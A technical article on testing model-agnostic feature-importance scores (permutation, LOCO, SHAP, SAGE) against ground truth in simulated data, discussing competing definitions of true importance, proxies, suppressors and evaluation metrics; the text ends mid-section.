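# Testing feature-importance scores against a known truth in simulation

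## What the simulation tests and how it runs

A feature-importance score measures how much one input of a predictive model matters for predicting an outcome. Machine-learning researchers call the inputs features, and statisticians call them variables or covariates. In a model of house prices, they might be the floor area and the neighbourhood. Many methods produce such scores, and they often give different results on the same data. To find out which to trust, researchers simulate data from a formula they choose and check whether a method recovers the importance that the formula implies. The methods covered here are model-agnostic, meaning they need only a model's predictions or the ability to retrain it, not knowledge of its inner structure. They score a feature over the whole data distribution rather than for one prediction.

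### Why real data cannot settle it

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a data scientist with 731 daily records of bike rentals and 12 features, such as temperature, season and humidity. She trains a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) that explains 90% of the variation in rentals on test data. Then she applies two importance methods and gets two different rankings. She can check the model's predictions against the actual rentals, but her data contain no true importance scores to check the rankings against. More records would make both rankings steadier but wouldn't show her which one is right.

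Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) later used the same bike data in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* to argue that the year adds no predictive power of its own, since several methods gave it a score of zero. They conceded that a sceptic could reply that the year does matter and that all those methods miss it. To answer this, they added an artificial feature that was correlated with the real ones but irrelevant by construction, so that they could check its scores against a known truth.

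Without an outside reference to check an explanation against, evaluators use internal criteria, such as how closely the explanation reproduces the model's output. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) compare this to judging a clustering without labels, and cite a review's count of more than 400 evaluation metrics.

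A simulation supplies the missing reference. In *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, Morris, White and Crowther (2017) write that the strength of such studies is that the researcher knows some "truth" from having generated the data. The drawback is that the result holds for the chosen scenarios, and choosing them is much of the difficulty because a scenario can favour one method over another.

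### One run, step by step

The steps below use a tiny example with three features and a full-scale study, *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026).

1. Choose a formula and an input distribution. Together they make up the ground-truth model. In the tiny example, $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are independent standard normal features and the outcome is $Y = 2X_1 + X_2 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance 1.25. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are drivers, meaning that the formula uses them. $X_3$ is a null feature: it is outside the formula and independent of everything in it. The formula contributes a variance of 4 + 1 = 5, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 5 / 1.25 = 4. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen aim for the same ratio, with 10 or 50 features and four formulas: a linear one, one with thresholds, one with mixed curves and one made only of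 products. Some of their features are proxies, which the formula does not use but which can correlate with a driver. They reassign the roles to different columns in every run, so that column order cannot affect the result.

2. Derive the true scores, written $\psi$, from the ground-truth model. One definition takes the rise in prediction error when a feature is missing. In the example the best possible prediction is $2X_1 + X_2$, with a mean squared error of 1.25. Without $X_1$ the best prediction is $X_2$ alone, and the error rises to 5.25, so $\psi_1 = 4$. The same reasoning gives $\psi_2 = 1$ and $\psi_3 = 0$. (Other definitions exist, and they can give other numbers.)

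3. Draw the data. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen draw 200 or 1,000 rows for training and a fresh sample of 2,000 rows for evaluation. The method under test sees the rows and never the formula. Morris and colleagues list it as a pitfall to confuse what the simulator can know with what the estimator can know. A method that received the true correlations, for instance, would have help that no analyst of real data gets.

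4. Fit a model to the training rows. The study fits six: three kinds of boosted trees, a penalised linear regression, and two tabular foundation models, which are large pretrained models that take the labelled rows as context instead of estimating new parameters.

5. Compute the importance scores of the fitted model, written $\varphi$, on the evaluation rows.

6. Compare $\varphi$ with $\psi$. The researcher can look at whether the drivers came out on top, whether the two orderings agree, and how far apart the numbers are. In code, van Kesteren (2025) suggests in *Tidy simulation*, the function that generates the data can pass the true values on to the function that analyses them, and each run then fills one row of a results table.

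7. Repeat with freshly drawn data. Each complete run is a replication. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen ran 50 replications for each of 48 scenarios, a number that they put down to computing cost; van Kesteren gives 500 or 1,000 as common. The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of replications, so 50 leave about three times as much of it as 500 would. Morris and colleagues ask researchers to report this error, and note that few do.

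### The scores under test

In the formulas below, $f$ is the fitted model, $X_{-j}$ is all features except $X_j$, and $L$ is the loss, a measure of prediction error such as the squared difference. $E$ is an average over the population, computed in practice over the evaluation rows.

Permutation importance measures how much worse the model predicts after someone shuffles one column. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, the guide of a widely used Python library, gives the recipe: score the model on a table, shuffle column $j$, score it again, repeat the shuffle several times and subtract the average from the original score. In terms of loss,

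$$\varphi_j = E[L(Y, f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))] - E[L(Y, f(X))],$$

where $\tilde X_j$ is the shuffled column. The method is cheap, because it trains nothing new. But shuffling also breaks the ties between $X_j$ and the other features, so the bike model may have to predict rentals for a midsummer day with frost.

Conditional permutation importance uses the same difference in loss but draws the replacement from the values that are plausible given the other features:

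$$\tilde X_j \sim P(X_j \mid X_{-j}).$$

A July day gets another July temperature, so the analyst has to estimate the conditional distribution of temperature, which is a separate modelling problem. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) offer four ways to do this in the R package *xplainfi*.

Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) trains the model a second time without the feature and compares the two losses:

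$$\varphi_j = E[L(Y, f_{-j}(X_{-j}))] - E[L(Y, f(X))].$$

Here $f_{-j}$ is the model retrained without feature $j$, so 50 features require 51 rounds of training, including one for the full model. Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that, under squared loss and with the best possible predictors, the conditional permutation score is exactly twice the LOCO score.

Single-feature refitting goes the other way. It trains a model on $X_j$ alone and measures the improvement over a constant prediction $c$:

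$$\varphi_j = E[L(Y, c)] - E[L(Y, f_j(X_j))].$$

It is also called leave-one-covariate-in or marginal refitting. Burk and colleagues think it is rarely useful in practice because simpler measures of association between two variables serve the same purpose.

The two remaining scores are based on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in the early 1950s as a way to divide joint earnings fairly among players. The players join one at a time, and each is credited with the increase in the total when they join. That increase depends on who has already joined, so it is averaged over every possible order. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives the example of a model that assigns patients a risk of 80 if they have both fever and cough, and practically 0 otherwise. The average risk is 20. For a patient with both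 symptoms, learning about the fever first raises the expected risk from 20 to 40, and learning about the cough then adds 40. In the opposite order, the cough adds 20 and the fever 40. Averaged over both orders, each symptom gets 30. In a survey of 34 people reported in the paper, the most common way to divide the 60 points above the average risk was an equal split.

For $p$ features and any function $v(S)$ that gives the worth of a group $S$ of them, the Shapley value of feature $j$ is

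$$\sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)].$$

The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) lists the fairness conditions that only this rule satisfies. Two of these are that the shares add up to the total gain and that a player who never adds anything gets nothing.

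SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applies the Shapley value to a single prediction, as in the fever example. The worth of a group is the expected prediction given the values of those features, $v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. To get one score per feature, analysts average the absolute SHAP values $\varphi_j(x_i)$ over $m$ rows of data:

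$$\varphi_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |\varphi_j(x_i)|.$$

This score is in the units of the prediction and does not use the actual outcomes $Y$. It measures how much a feature changes the predictions, whether or not the change makes them more accurate.

SAGE, which Covert and colleagues proposed, applies the Shapley value to accuracy instead. The worth of a group is the reduction in loss that the model achieves with those features, compared with predicting its average every time:

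$$v(S) = E[L(Y, E[f(X)])] - E[L(Y, E[f(X) \mid X_S])].$$

The SAGE scores of all features add up to the model's total gain in accuracy. A variant that needs less computation ignores correlations between features when it fills in the missing ones. The number of groups of features doubles with each added feature, from 1,024 for 10 features to about a quadrillion for 50, so software samples the groups at random. Even so, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen computed SAGE only for their scenarios with 10 features.

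The tiny example shows how these definitions relate. Suppose that training had found the formula exactly, so that $f(X) = 2X_1 + X_2$, and that the refitted models were also the best possible. Under squared loss the scores would be:

| Score | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional permutation importance | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| LOCO | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Single-feature refitting | 4 | 1 | 0 |
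| Mean absolute SHAP | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0 |
| SAGE | 4 | 1 | 0 |

All six methods rank the features in the same order, but $X_1$'s score is twice $X_2$'s under SHAP and four times $X_2$'s under the others. So comparing the size of two scores takes some care even when the model has no error. The agreement on order also depends on the simple set-up, and can disappear when features are correlated.

### Three questions a test can ask

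A researcher may want a feature-importance score to describe the fitted model correctly, to describe the population the data came from, or to identify the drivers of the outcome. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen treat these as separate goals, and a score can meet one without meeting the others.

Suppose that training on a small sample produced $f(X) = 2X_1 + X_2 + 0.5X_3$, which gives the null feature $X_3$ some weight by accident. The mean absolute SHAP values are now 1.60, 0.80 and 0.40. They describe the model correctly, since $X_3$ does affect its predictions, but they are wrong about the population, where the score of $X_3$ should be zero. They still pass the test of finding the drivers, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ rank highest. Permutation importance would give $X_3$ zero on fresh data, since shuffling it doesn't reduce accuracy.

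The question about the fitted model is the right one for someone auditing a model already in use. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues choose it deliberately because they hold that an explanation should be faithful to the model even where the model relies on a spurious correlation. But the answer may not hold for the population. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) points out that many models can predict about equally well while relying on different features, so a faithful account of one may be wrong for another. Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that, for scientists who use a model to learn about the world, the model is only a surrogate for the unknown process that generated the data. The questions about the population and about the drivers are therefore the main subject here.

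A feature outside the formula can also have a higher true score than one inside it. If we add to the tiny example a proxy $X_4$ that has a correlation of 0.9 with $X_1$ and is independent of $X_2$, its true score under single-feature refitting is $0.9^2 \times 4 = 3.24$, well above the score of 1 for the driver $X_2$. A method that recovered every true score perfectly would then rank $X_4$ above $X_2$. This ranking would be a mistake in a study that counts drivers among the top-ranked features, but correct in one that compares estimated with true scores.

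## What counts as the true importance score

A researcher who has chosen the formula and the input distribution knows everything about the simulated population, but she can't determine a feature's true score until she also chooses a definition of importance. The choice hardly mattered in the tiny example because the features were independent and the formula was a plain sum. When features correlate or interact, two researchers using the same formula can get different but correct true scores if they define importance differently.

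### Predictive value and four definitions

Most definitions build on one quantity, which Yasenov and Adams-Cohen call the predictive value of a group of features $S$:

$$v(S) = R^*_{\varnothing} - R^*_S.$$

Here $R^*_S$ is the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach with only the features in $S$, and $R^*_{\varnothing}$ is the lowest that a constant prediction could reach. SAGE uses a similar function but computes it from a fitted model, whereas this one describes the population and involves no training. Under squared loss the best prediction is the average outcome given the features, and the predictive value is simply the variance of that prediction:

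$$v(S) = \mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid X_S]).$$

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen use four definitions of the true score $\psi_j$:

- Marginal importance is $v(\{j\})$, the value of the feature on its own.
- Conditional importance is $v(\text{all}) - v(\text{all but } j)$, the value that the feature adds when all the others are already available.
- Shapley importance is the value that the feature adds on average, over all the orders in which the features could join.
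- Structural importance is 1 if the best prediction needs the feature and 0 if some function of the other features gives the same prediction. Under squared loss it is 1 exactly when conditional importance is above zero.

Papers use different names for these scores. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach, 2022) lists the marginal score as "bivariate" and the conditional score as "ablation".

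A small example shows how the definitions differ. Let $Y = X_1 + \varepsilon$, and let $X_2$ be a proxy whose correlation with $X_1$ is 0.6. Both features are normal with variance 1. With $X_1$ alone, the best prediction is $X_1$, so $v(\{1\}) = 1$. With $X_2$ alone, the best prediction is $0.6X_2$, which has variance 0.36, so $v(\{2\}) = 0.36$. Adding $X_2$ to $X_1$ doesn't improve the prediction, so $v(\{1,2\}) = 1$.

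These three numbers determine the scores. The marginal scores are 1 for $X_1$ and 0.36 for $X_2$. The conditional scores are 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 for $X_1$ and 1 − 1 = 0 for $X_2$. For the Shapley scores, $X_1$ contributes 1 if it is added first and 0.64 if it is added second, for an average of 0.82. $X_2$ contributes 0.36 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, for an average of 0.18.

Permutation importance needs a separate target because $v(S)$ doesn't reflect the unrealistic rows that shuffling creates. The natural choice is the score the method would give if the model were the true function, which here is $f(X) = X_1$. Shuffling $X_1$ replaces it with an independent copy $X_1'$, which raises the loss by $E[(X_1 - X_1')^2] = 2$. Shuffling $X_2$ leaves the loss unchanged, so the true scores are 2 for $X_1$ and 0 for $X_2$.

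| Definition | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | Method that targets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1 | 0.36 | Single-feature refitting |
| Conditional | 0.64 | 0 | LOCO, or half the conditional permutation score |
| Shapley | 0.82 | 0.18 | SAGE |
| Permutation importance of the true function | 2 | 0 | Permutation importance |
| Structural | 1 | 0 | None of its own; any method's top-ranked features |

A method "targets" a definition if its scores approach the true ones as its fitted models approach the best possible predictions. The halving in the second row arises because the variance of any random quantity is half the average squared difference between two independent draws of it. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) use this fact in their proof in *Disentangled Feature Importance*. Retraining without a feature increases the model's error by the variance that the feature accounted for, while replacing the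 feature's value compares one draw with another and so counts that variance twice. This holds for squared loss, but under other losses the two methods may have different targets.

Only the version of SAGE that accounts for correlations between features belongs in the Shapley row. The variant that ignores them takes less compute, but its true scores in this example are 1 and 0 because, under it, knowing $X_2$ never changes the prediction. Reyero Lobo and colleagues therefore treat the two variants as estimates of different quantities, despite the shared name. Mean absolute SHAP does not match any of the definitions based on $v(S)$ because it does not measure accuracy. To test it, a researcher would have to use the mean absolute SHAP values of the true function as the true scores.

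The true importance score also depends on the loss function. Reyero Lobo and colleagues repeat an example from Ewald and colleagues in which $Y$ is normal with mean $X_1$ and variance $X_2$. Under squared loss, $X_2$ has zero importance because it affects the spread of $Y$ but not its mean. It would have positive importance under a loss that scores the whole predicted distribution.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen calculate exact Shapley scores for simulations with 50 features, which have far too many groups to evaluate one by one. They do this by choosing formulas that are sums of terms, each involving a separate, independent block of features. The Shapley score of a sum is the sum of the Shapley scores, so they never have to work with more than four features at a time. With normally distributed inputs, they can also calculate each $v(S)$ from hand-derived formulas instead of estimating it.

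### A flawless method can appear to err

Suppose LOCO works perfectly on the proxy example and returns 0.64 for $X_1$ and 0 for $X_2$. A researcher who took the marginal scores as the truth would conclude that LOCO was off by 0.36 on both features, and one who took the Shapley scores as the truth would conclude that it was off by 0.18 on both. Similarly, if SAGE worked perfectly but was checked against the conditional scores, it would appear to give a false positive for $X_2$.

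Putting the scores on a common scale helps only a little. If we divide each pair by its sum, LOCO and permutation importance both become 1 and 0, but the Shapley pair stays at 0.82 and 0.18.

The order of the features can change as well. Raise the correlation between $X_1$ and its proxy to 0.9, and add a second driver $X_3$ that is independent of both, has variance 1 and enters the formula with a coefficient of 0.6:

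| Definition | $X_1$ | $X_2$ (proxy) | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Conditional | 0.19 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Shapley | 0.595 | 0.405 | 0.36 |
| Permutation importance of the true function | 2 | 0 | 0.72 |

$X_3$ ranks first under the conditional definition and last under the marginal one. Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones, is −0.5 between these two rows. So a study that used marginal scores as its truth would report that a perfect LOCO does worse than random rankings, whose correlation with the truth averages zero.

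Published disagreements can be about the definition of importance rather than the score. Reyero Lobo and colleagues simulated a version of the two-feature example, trained boosted trees on 10,000 rows, repeated this 100 times and found that SAGE gave the irrelevant feature, $X_2$, a score clearly above zero. They present this as a failing that could lead to false discoveries. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen write that sharing credit with a proxy in this way "is not an error". The Shapley definition requires a positive score for $X_2$, so the two papers disagree only about whether a scientist should want that definition.

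Reyero Lobo and colleagues also ran all their methods on ten correlated features. Methods with the same target gave an important feature similar scores, whether they retrained the model, shuffled a column or averaged a feature out, but methods with different targets did not. The team concludes that comparing methods with different targets is not meaningful. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, likewise warn against benchmarking methods against one another unless they are known to share a notion of relevance. This seems right for comparing the size or order of scores. It is probably too strict for a study that tests only which method ranks the drivers highest, because the researcher has then chosen the set of drivers as a common target.

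### Interactions and suppressors

Interactions between features, like correlations, can make the definitions disagree. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen give the example $Y = ZW + \varepsilon$, where $Z$ and $W$ are independent standard normal features and $Q$ is a proxy for $Z$. Knowing $Z$ alone does not help predict $Y$, because $W$ averages zero and so the average outcome is zero whatever the value of $Z$. The same is true of knowing only $W$ or only $Q$. All three marginal scores are therefore zero, although $Z$ and $W$ together account for everything in $Y$ except the noise.

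The proxy $Q$ adds no predictive value once $Z$ is known, so its conditional score is zero. Its Shapley score is positive because $Q$ does add value in one of the six possible orders, where it is added after $W$ and before $Z$. There it is the best available substitute for $Z$, and with a correlation of 0.6 it raises the predictive value by 0.36. Averaging over the six orders gives $Q$ a Shapley score of 0.36 / 6 = 0.06.

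A suppressor is a feature that has no association with the outcome but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. Let $S$ and $D$ be independent standard normal quantities, a signal and a distractor, and let

$$X_1 = S + D, \qquad X_2 = D, \qquad Y = S.$$

$X_2$ is independent of $Y$, so it can't help predict $Y$ on its own. $X_1$ alone explains half the variance of $Y$. But $X_1 - X_2$ equals $Y$ exactly, so the best predictor subtracts $X_2$ from $X_1$ and makes no errors.

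| Definition | $Z$ | $W$ | $Q$ (proxy) | $X_1$ | $X_2$ (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.64 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shapley | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Permutation importance of the true function | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a medical test. A blood marker indicates a disease, but its normal level differs between the sexes, and the disease is equally common in both. A model diagnoses better if it subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex. A clinician who sees that sex has a high importance score may wrongly conclude that it is a risk factor.

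Harel and colleagues describe a case with the same structure. Smoking causes cancer and makes people chew more gum, and doctors recommend gum to people with earache. The dataset includes gum chewing and earache but not smoking. Earache is unrelated to cancer, but a gum chewer without earache is more likely to smoke than one with earache. A model with both features therefore gives earache some importance. They point out that a naive reader might conclude earaches help to predict cancer.

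The suppressor example also makes the word "driver" ambiguous. The researcher generated the features from the outcome, and the formula for the outcome, $Y = S$, contains neither $X_1$ nor $X_2$. Both features are drivers if the word means a feature that the best prediction needs, but only $X_1$ is if it means a feature that carries the signal. Researchers who generate data this way have to state which definition they are using before they can count errors in the importance scores.

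### When a feature should score zero

Several groups have tried to define true importance by listing properties that any good score must have. Their lists differ most on which features should score zero.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose a "minimal axiom": a feature's true score should be zero if and only if the feature is independent of the outcome given all the other features, meaning it has no information of its own. The proxy $X_2$ must then score zero, which rules out marginal and Shapley importance. Conditional importance satisfies the axiom, and they stress that permutation importance does too. They argue that the best predictor already ignores a feature with no information of its own, so shuffling that feature does not worsen its predictions. This contradicts many textbooks and papers, which hold that shuffling a column can only detect marginal association. The argument concerns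 the true function, however, and a model trained on limited data may still rely on the proxy.

This axiom is attractive mainly because it links importance to variable selection, where statisticians have tests with known error rates for exactly this kind of independence. But when features overlap heavily, conditional scores can make real drivers look negligible. Some formulas in Yasenov and Adams-Cohen's study use the average of two correlated features, $(X_1 + X_2)/2$. At a correlation of 0.9, the pair has a predictive value of 0.95, but each feature has a conditional score of only about 0.05 because the other provides most of the same information. The Shapley definition gives each feature 0.475.

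Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021) call this shrinkage correlation bias in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*. In a linear formula, the conditional score is the squared coefficient multiplied by the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. In the proxy example that is $1^2 \times (1 - 0.36) = 0.64$, and at a correlation of 0.9 it would be 0.19, although the coefficient of $X_1$ is 1 in both cases. Permutation importance doesn't shrink in this way. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) derives both results and takes no position on which behaviour is better.

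Verdinelli and Wasserman do take one. The axioms in their later paper, *Feature Importance* (2023), are:

- The score is zero if and only if the best prediction does not depend on the feature.
- The score stays the same if we remove the correlation between the feature and the others and leave everything else alone.
- In a linear formula, the score is the squared coefficient.

Their decorrelated LOCO meets all three. It is the value LOCO would take if the feature were independent of the other features. In the proxy example, it is 1 for $X_1$ and 0 for $X_2$.

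Reyero Lobo and colleagues accept the substance of the first axiom but object to the second. When predicting house prices, the number of rooms and the floor area provide mostly the same information. Someone who wants to know what each feature adds beyond the other would want its score lowered to account for the overlap. For that purpose, the change in the score is informative, and removing it would distort the result.

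Data also cannot always determine a correlation-free score. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are identical, the formulas $Y = X_1$ and $Y = X_2$ produce the same data. Verdinelli and Wasserman say that the importance is then "not identified", meaning that no amount of data could determine it. Someone who wrote the simulation could still assign scores of 1 and 0 based on the formula they used, but it would be unfair to penalize a method for failing to recover them.

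The Shapley axioms are instead meant to divide a total fairly. Besides the two conditions described earlier, they require that two features that add the same to every group get the same score (symmetry), and that the scores for a sum of two value functions are the sums of the separate scores (linearity). Only the Shapley definition guarantees that the scores add up to the total. In the proxy example, where the total predictive value is 1, the marginal scores add up to 1.36 and the conditional ones to 0.64. The drawback of the Shapley definition is that a feature scores zero only if it adds nothing to any group, and a proxy always adds something to the group that lacks its driver.

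Some critics think Shapley scores still undervalue correlated features. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Ernst and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an outcome that is true when $f_1$ is true and at least one of $f_2$ and $f_3$ is. The Shapley scores are 0.65 for $f_1$ and 0.15 for each of the others. If the data contain three extra copies of $f_1$, then $f_1$ and its copies each score 0.15 while $f_2$ and $f_3$ rise to 0.18, so the most important feature now ranks last. A biologist who suspected one mechanism and measured many proteins related to it would find all of them ranked lower as a result. Catav and colleagues propose scoring a feature by the most it adds to any group of features, because copying a feature doesn't change that amount. Under that rule, the proxy in the first example scores 0.36.

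Reyero Lobo et al. and Catav et al. both argue from what a scientist wants, but they disagree about whether a proxy feature should count as important. They seem to have different scientists in mind. One wants a short list of features with no redundancy, while the other wants to know which genes are worth an experiment and doesn't want to miss one merely because it is correlated with another.

Wilming and colleagues hold that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical association with the outcome on its own. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a proxy may score above zero but doesn't have to. A suppressor has no such association, so it must score zero. They tested many popular methods on simulated images in which some pixels were suppressors, and most methods, including SHAP and permutation-based ones, did not distinguish these pixels from the important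 ones.

| Requirement | Proxy | Suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal axiom | Must be zero | Must not be zero |
| Verdinelli and Wasserman's axioms | Must be zero | Must not be zero |
| Shapley axioms | Above zero | Above zero |
| Association with the outcome | May be above zero | Must be zero |

So no score can satisfy both the minimal axiom and the association requirement in every population. The methods that gave weight to suppressor pixels were correct to do so under the minimal axiom.

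The association requirement can exclude features that matter only in combination. Suppose that $Y$ is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins shows heads. Each coin by itself is independent of $Y$, so neither could count as important, although together they determine $Y$. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) includes an image task of this type and loosens the requirement so that a feature may also count if it is associated with the outcome "by construction". Both coins can then count, but the test now relies on the researcher's knowledge of how she made the data instead of a property that anyone could check in the data.

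### The objection that no ground truth exists

Because experts disagree about what importance is, the "true" scores in a simulation may reflect a preference rather than a fact. Harel and colleagues prove that some reasonable requirements for importance scores contradict each other. One is that when a model predicts the outcome perfectly, the scores for the model and for the data should agree. This requirement is incompatible with the properties behind SHAP, except in the useless case where every group of features has zero value. For example, if a dataset records height in both centimetres and inches, one model may use only the centimetres column while another uses both columns equally. The two models make identical predictions but have different importance scores, even though the two columns matter equally in the world.

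Raskutti and colleagues agree that no definition is universally correct. They distinguish five ways in which a feature can be irrelevant: the prediction function does not depend on it; it is independent of the outcome on its own; it is independent of the outcome given the other features; leaving it out does not raise the lowest achievable error; or intervening to change it does not affect the outcome. They regard these as different scientific questions, each with its own answer, rather than as estimates of the same quantity.

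I find no better reply to the objection than that one, and the practical cases bear it out.

 Yasenov and Adams-Cohen match each definition to a decision:

- Marginal importance suits someone who is screening features, or who wants to know how far a single cheap measurement would go.
- Conditional importance suits someone who already has the other features and is deciding whether to pay for one more.
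- Shapley importance suits someone who has several correlated measurements of the same thing and must divide the credit among them.
- Structural importance suits someone who only wants to know whether a feature belongs in the formula.

Du and colleagues make a similar distinction. They consider conditional importance right for selecting features, and propose a separate score for describing how a predictive signal is spread over correlated measurements. For linear formulas with normally distributed features, their score reduces to a classical formula for dividing up the explained variance. In the proxy example, that classical formula gives 0.82 and 0.18, the same as Shapley.

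A second version of the objection concerns the fitted model. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) study explanations of single predictions from models in a Rashomon set, a group of models that predict about equally well, possibly for different reasons. They argue that real situations have no oracle to supply the right explanation, and that scoring explanations against a fixed truth rewards a method for explaining every model in the set the same way. For example, if one model has coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3 and another has 0.5 and 0.3, the usual measures of agreement in sign and rank favour the same explanation for both.

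This is a serious fault for an auditor choosing between those two models, but it matters much less for questions about the population, where a simulation does provide the true answer. Clark and colleagues concede a related point about their own benchmark, that a model may use only some of the truly important pixels and that this "must be considered equally correct".

Burk and colleagues add a level they call learner importance between the single model and the population. It describes how much a learning algorithm relies on a feature when it trains on samples of a given size. An algorithm that can't detect a weak driver in 200 rows gives that driver little learner importance, even though the formula includes it. A study of the algorithm would need to use scores averaged over many training samples of 200 rows as the truth, rather than the population scores.

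The reply obliges the researcher to choose both the definition and the question it is meant to answer before seeing the results. In the three-feature example above, each of the four definitions makes a different method look perfect, so a researcher who picked the definition afterward could choose which method wins.

### Scores borrowed from another method

Some studies avoid the choice by taking another method's scores as the truth. In *Explaining and visualizing black-box models through counterfactual paths*, Pfeifer, Krzyzinski and colleagues (2023) trained a random forest on simulated data with two relevant features and some noise features. They used the forest's own Gini impurity scores as ground truth. These scores add up how much the splits on each feature help to separate the classes. They then correlated the scores of several other methods with the Gini scores. In one of their settings,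 the average correlation was 0.95 for permutation importance, 0.94 for their own new method, 0.90 for SHAP and 0.72 for LIME, another explanation method.

Using the forest's impurity score to test whether other scores are right is circular, because the impurity score is itself an estimate of importance, with its own definition and errors, and needs checking as much as the others do. A high correlation means that two methods give similar scores, which may be because both are right or because they share a bias. A method that improved on the forest would be rated worse for each error it corrected.

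Pfeifer and colleagues had used impurity scores as the truth when grading other methods, including LIME and the new method. They acknowledge that these scores are biased, and they ran a second test against the features they had actually simulated, which shows how inaccurate the scores can be. With correlated features and two noise features, the impurity scores picked out 99.5% of the relevant features on average. With ten noise features they picked out 64.5%, slightly less than LIME (65.5%) and the new method (67.0%).

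A forest has no single correct set of importance scores either, which weakens the defence that the first test is about the forest and not the data. Impurity scores describe how the forest separated the classes during training, while permutation scores describe how much the trained forest's accuracy depends on each column. One method is a valid reference for another when both are meant to calculate the same quantity for the same model, as when a researcher checks a sampled Shapley score against the exact calculation.

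## Checking whether the true drivers are found

The least detailed truth a simulation can supply is a list of the features that matter. The researcher can write this list from the simulation's formula, without exact true scores, once she has decided whether proxies and suppressors count as drivers. She then checks whether a method scores the listed features above the rest, ignoring the order among the drivers.

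### Counting drivers among the top k features

Suppose that 10 of 50 features are drivers and that the researcher selects the $k$ features with the highest scores. Precision is the share of the selected features that are drivers, and recall is the share of the drivers that she selected. F1 combines the two. If $S$ is the set of drivers and $\hat S_k$ the selected set,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|\hat S_k \cap S|}{k + |S|}.$$

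The same ranking can look better or worse depending on $k$:

| $k$ | Drivers selected | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

All three measures agree when $k$ equals the true number of drivers, because precision and recall then divide the same count by the same number. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen always set $k$ this way. For marginal, conditional and Shapley importance, their true set contains every feature whose true score is above zero, however small, so a proxy can be in the set for Shapley importance but not for conditional importance. A high F1 is easier to get by chance when the true set is larger. Picking 10 of 50 features at random gives an average F1 of 0.2 if the true set has 10 features, but picking 35 gives 0.7 if it has 35.

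In real data, nobody knows how many features are drivers. Li and Melikechi (2026), in *Just Add Noise*, remark that analysts often keep the top $k$ features with little or no explanation of how they chose $k$. A wrong $k$ affects the error rates. Mi, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Permutation-based identification of important biomarkers for complex diseases via machine learning models*, simulated 100 features with 5 drivers. For methods that only rank features, such as SHAP, they selected the top 10. Even with a perfect ranking, the top 10 would include 5 of the 95 non-drivers, or 5.3%.

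A stricter test is whether the top $k$ features are exactly the right ones. Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, applied this test to boosted trees on simulated data with six relevant features, using 100 resampled versions of each dataset. SAGE almost never recovered all six in the first dataset but usually did in a second, which had twice as many examples of the rarer class per feature. Mean absolute SHAP still rarely recovered all six in the second dataset.

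### Areas that need no cutoff

A researcher can avoid choosing $k$ by trying every possible cutoff. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false positive rate, which is the share of non-drivers above the cutoff. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen driver outscores a randomly chosen non-driver, so it is 0.5 for random rankings and 1 for perfect ones. The area under the precision-recall curve is also 1 for a perfect ranking, but for a random one it is close to the share of features that are drivers. The curve always ends at a precision equal to that share, as *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) shows, because the lowest cutoff selects every feature.

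The two areas can disagree sharply when nulls far outnumber drivers. Take 1,000 features, of which 10 are drivers and 990 are nulls, and consider three rankings (the precision-recall areas join the points of the curve with straight lines):

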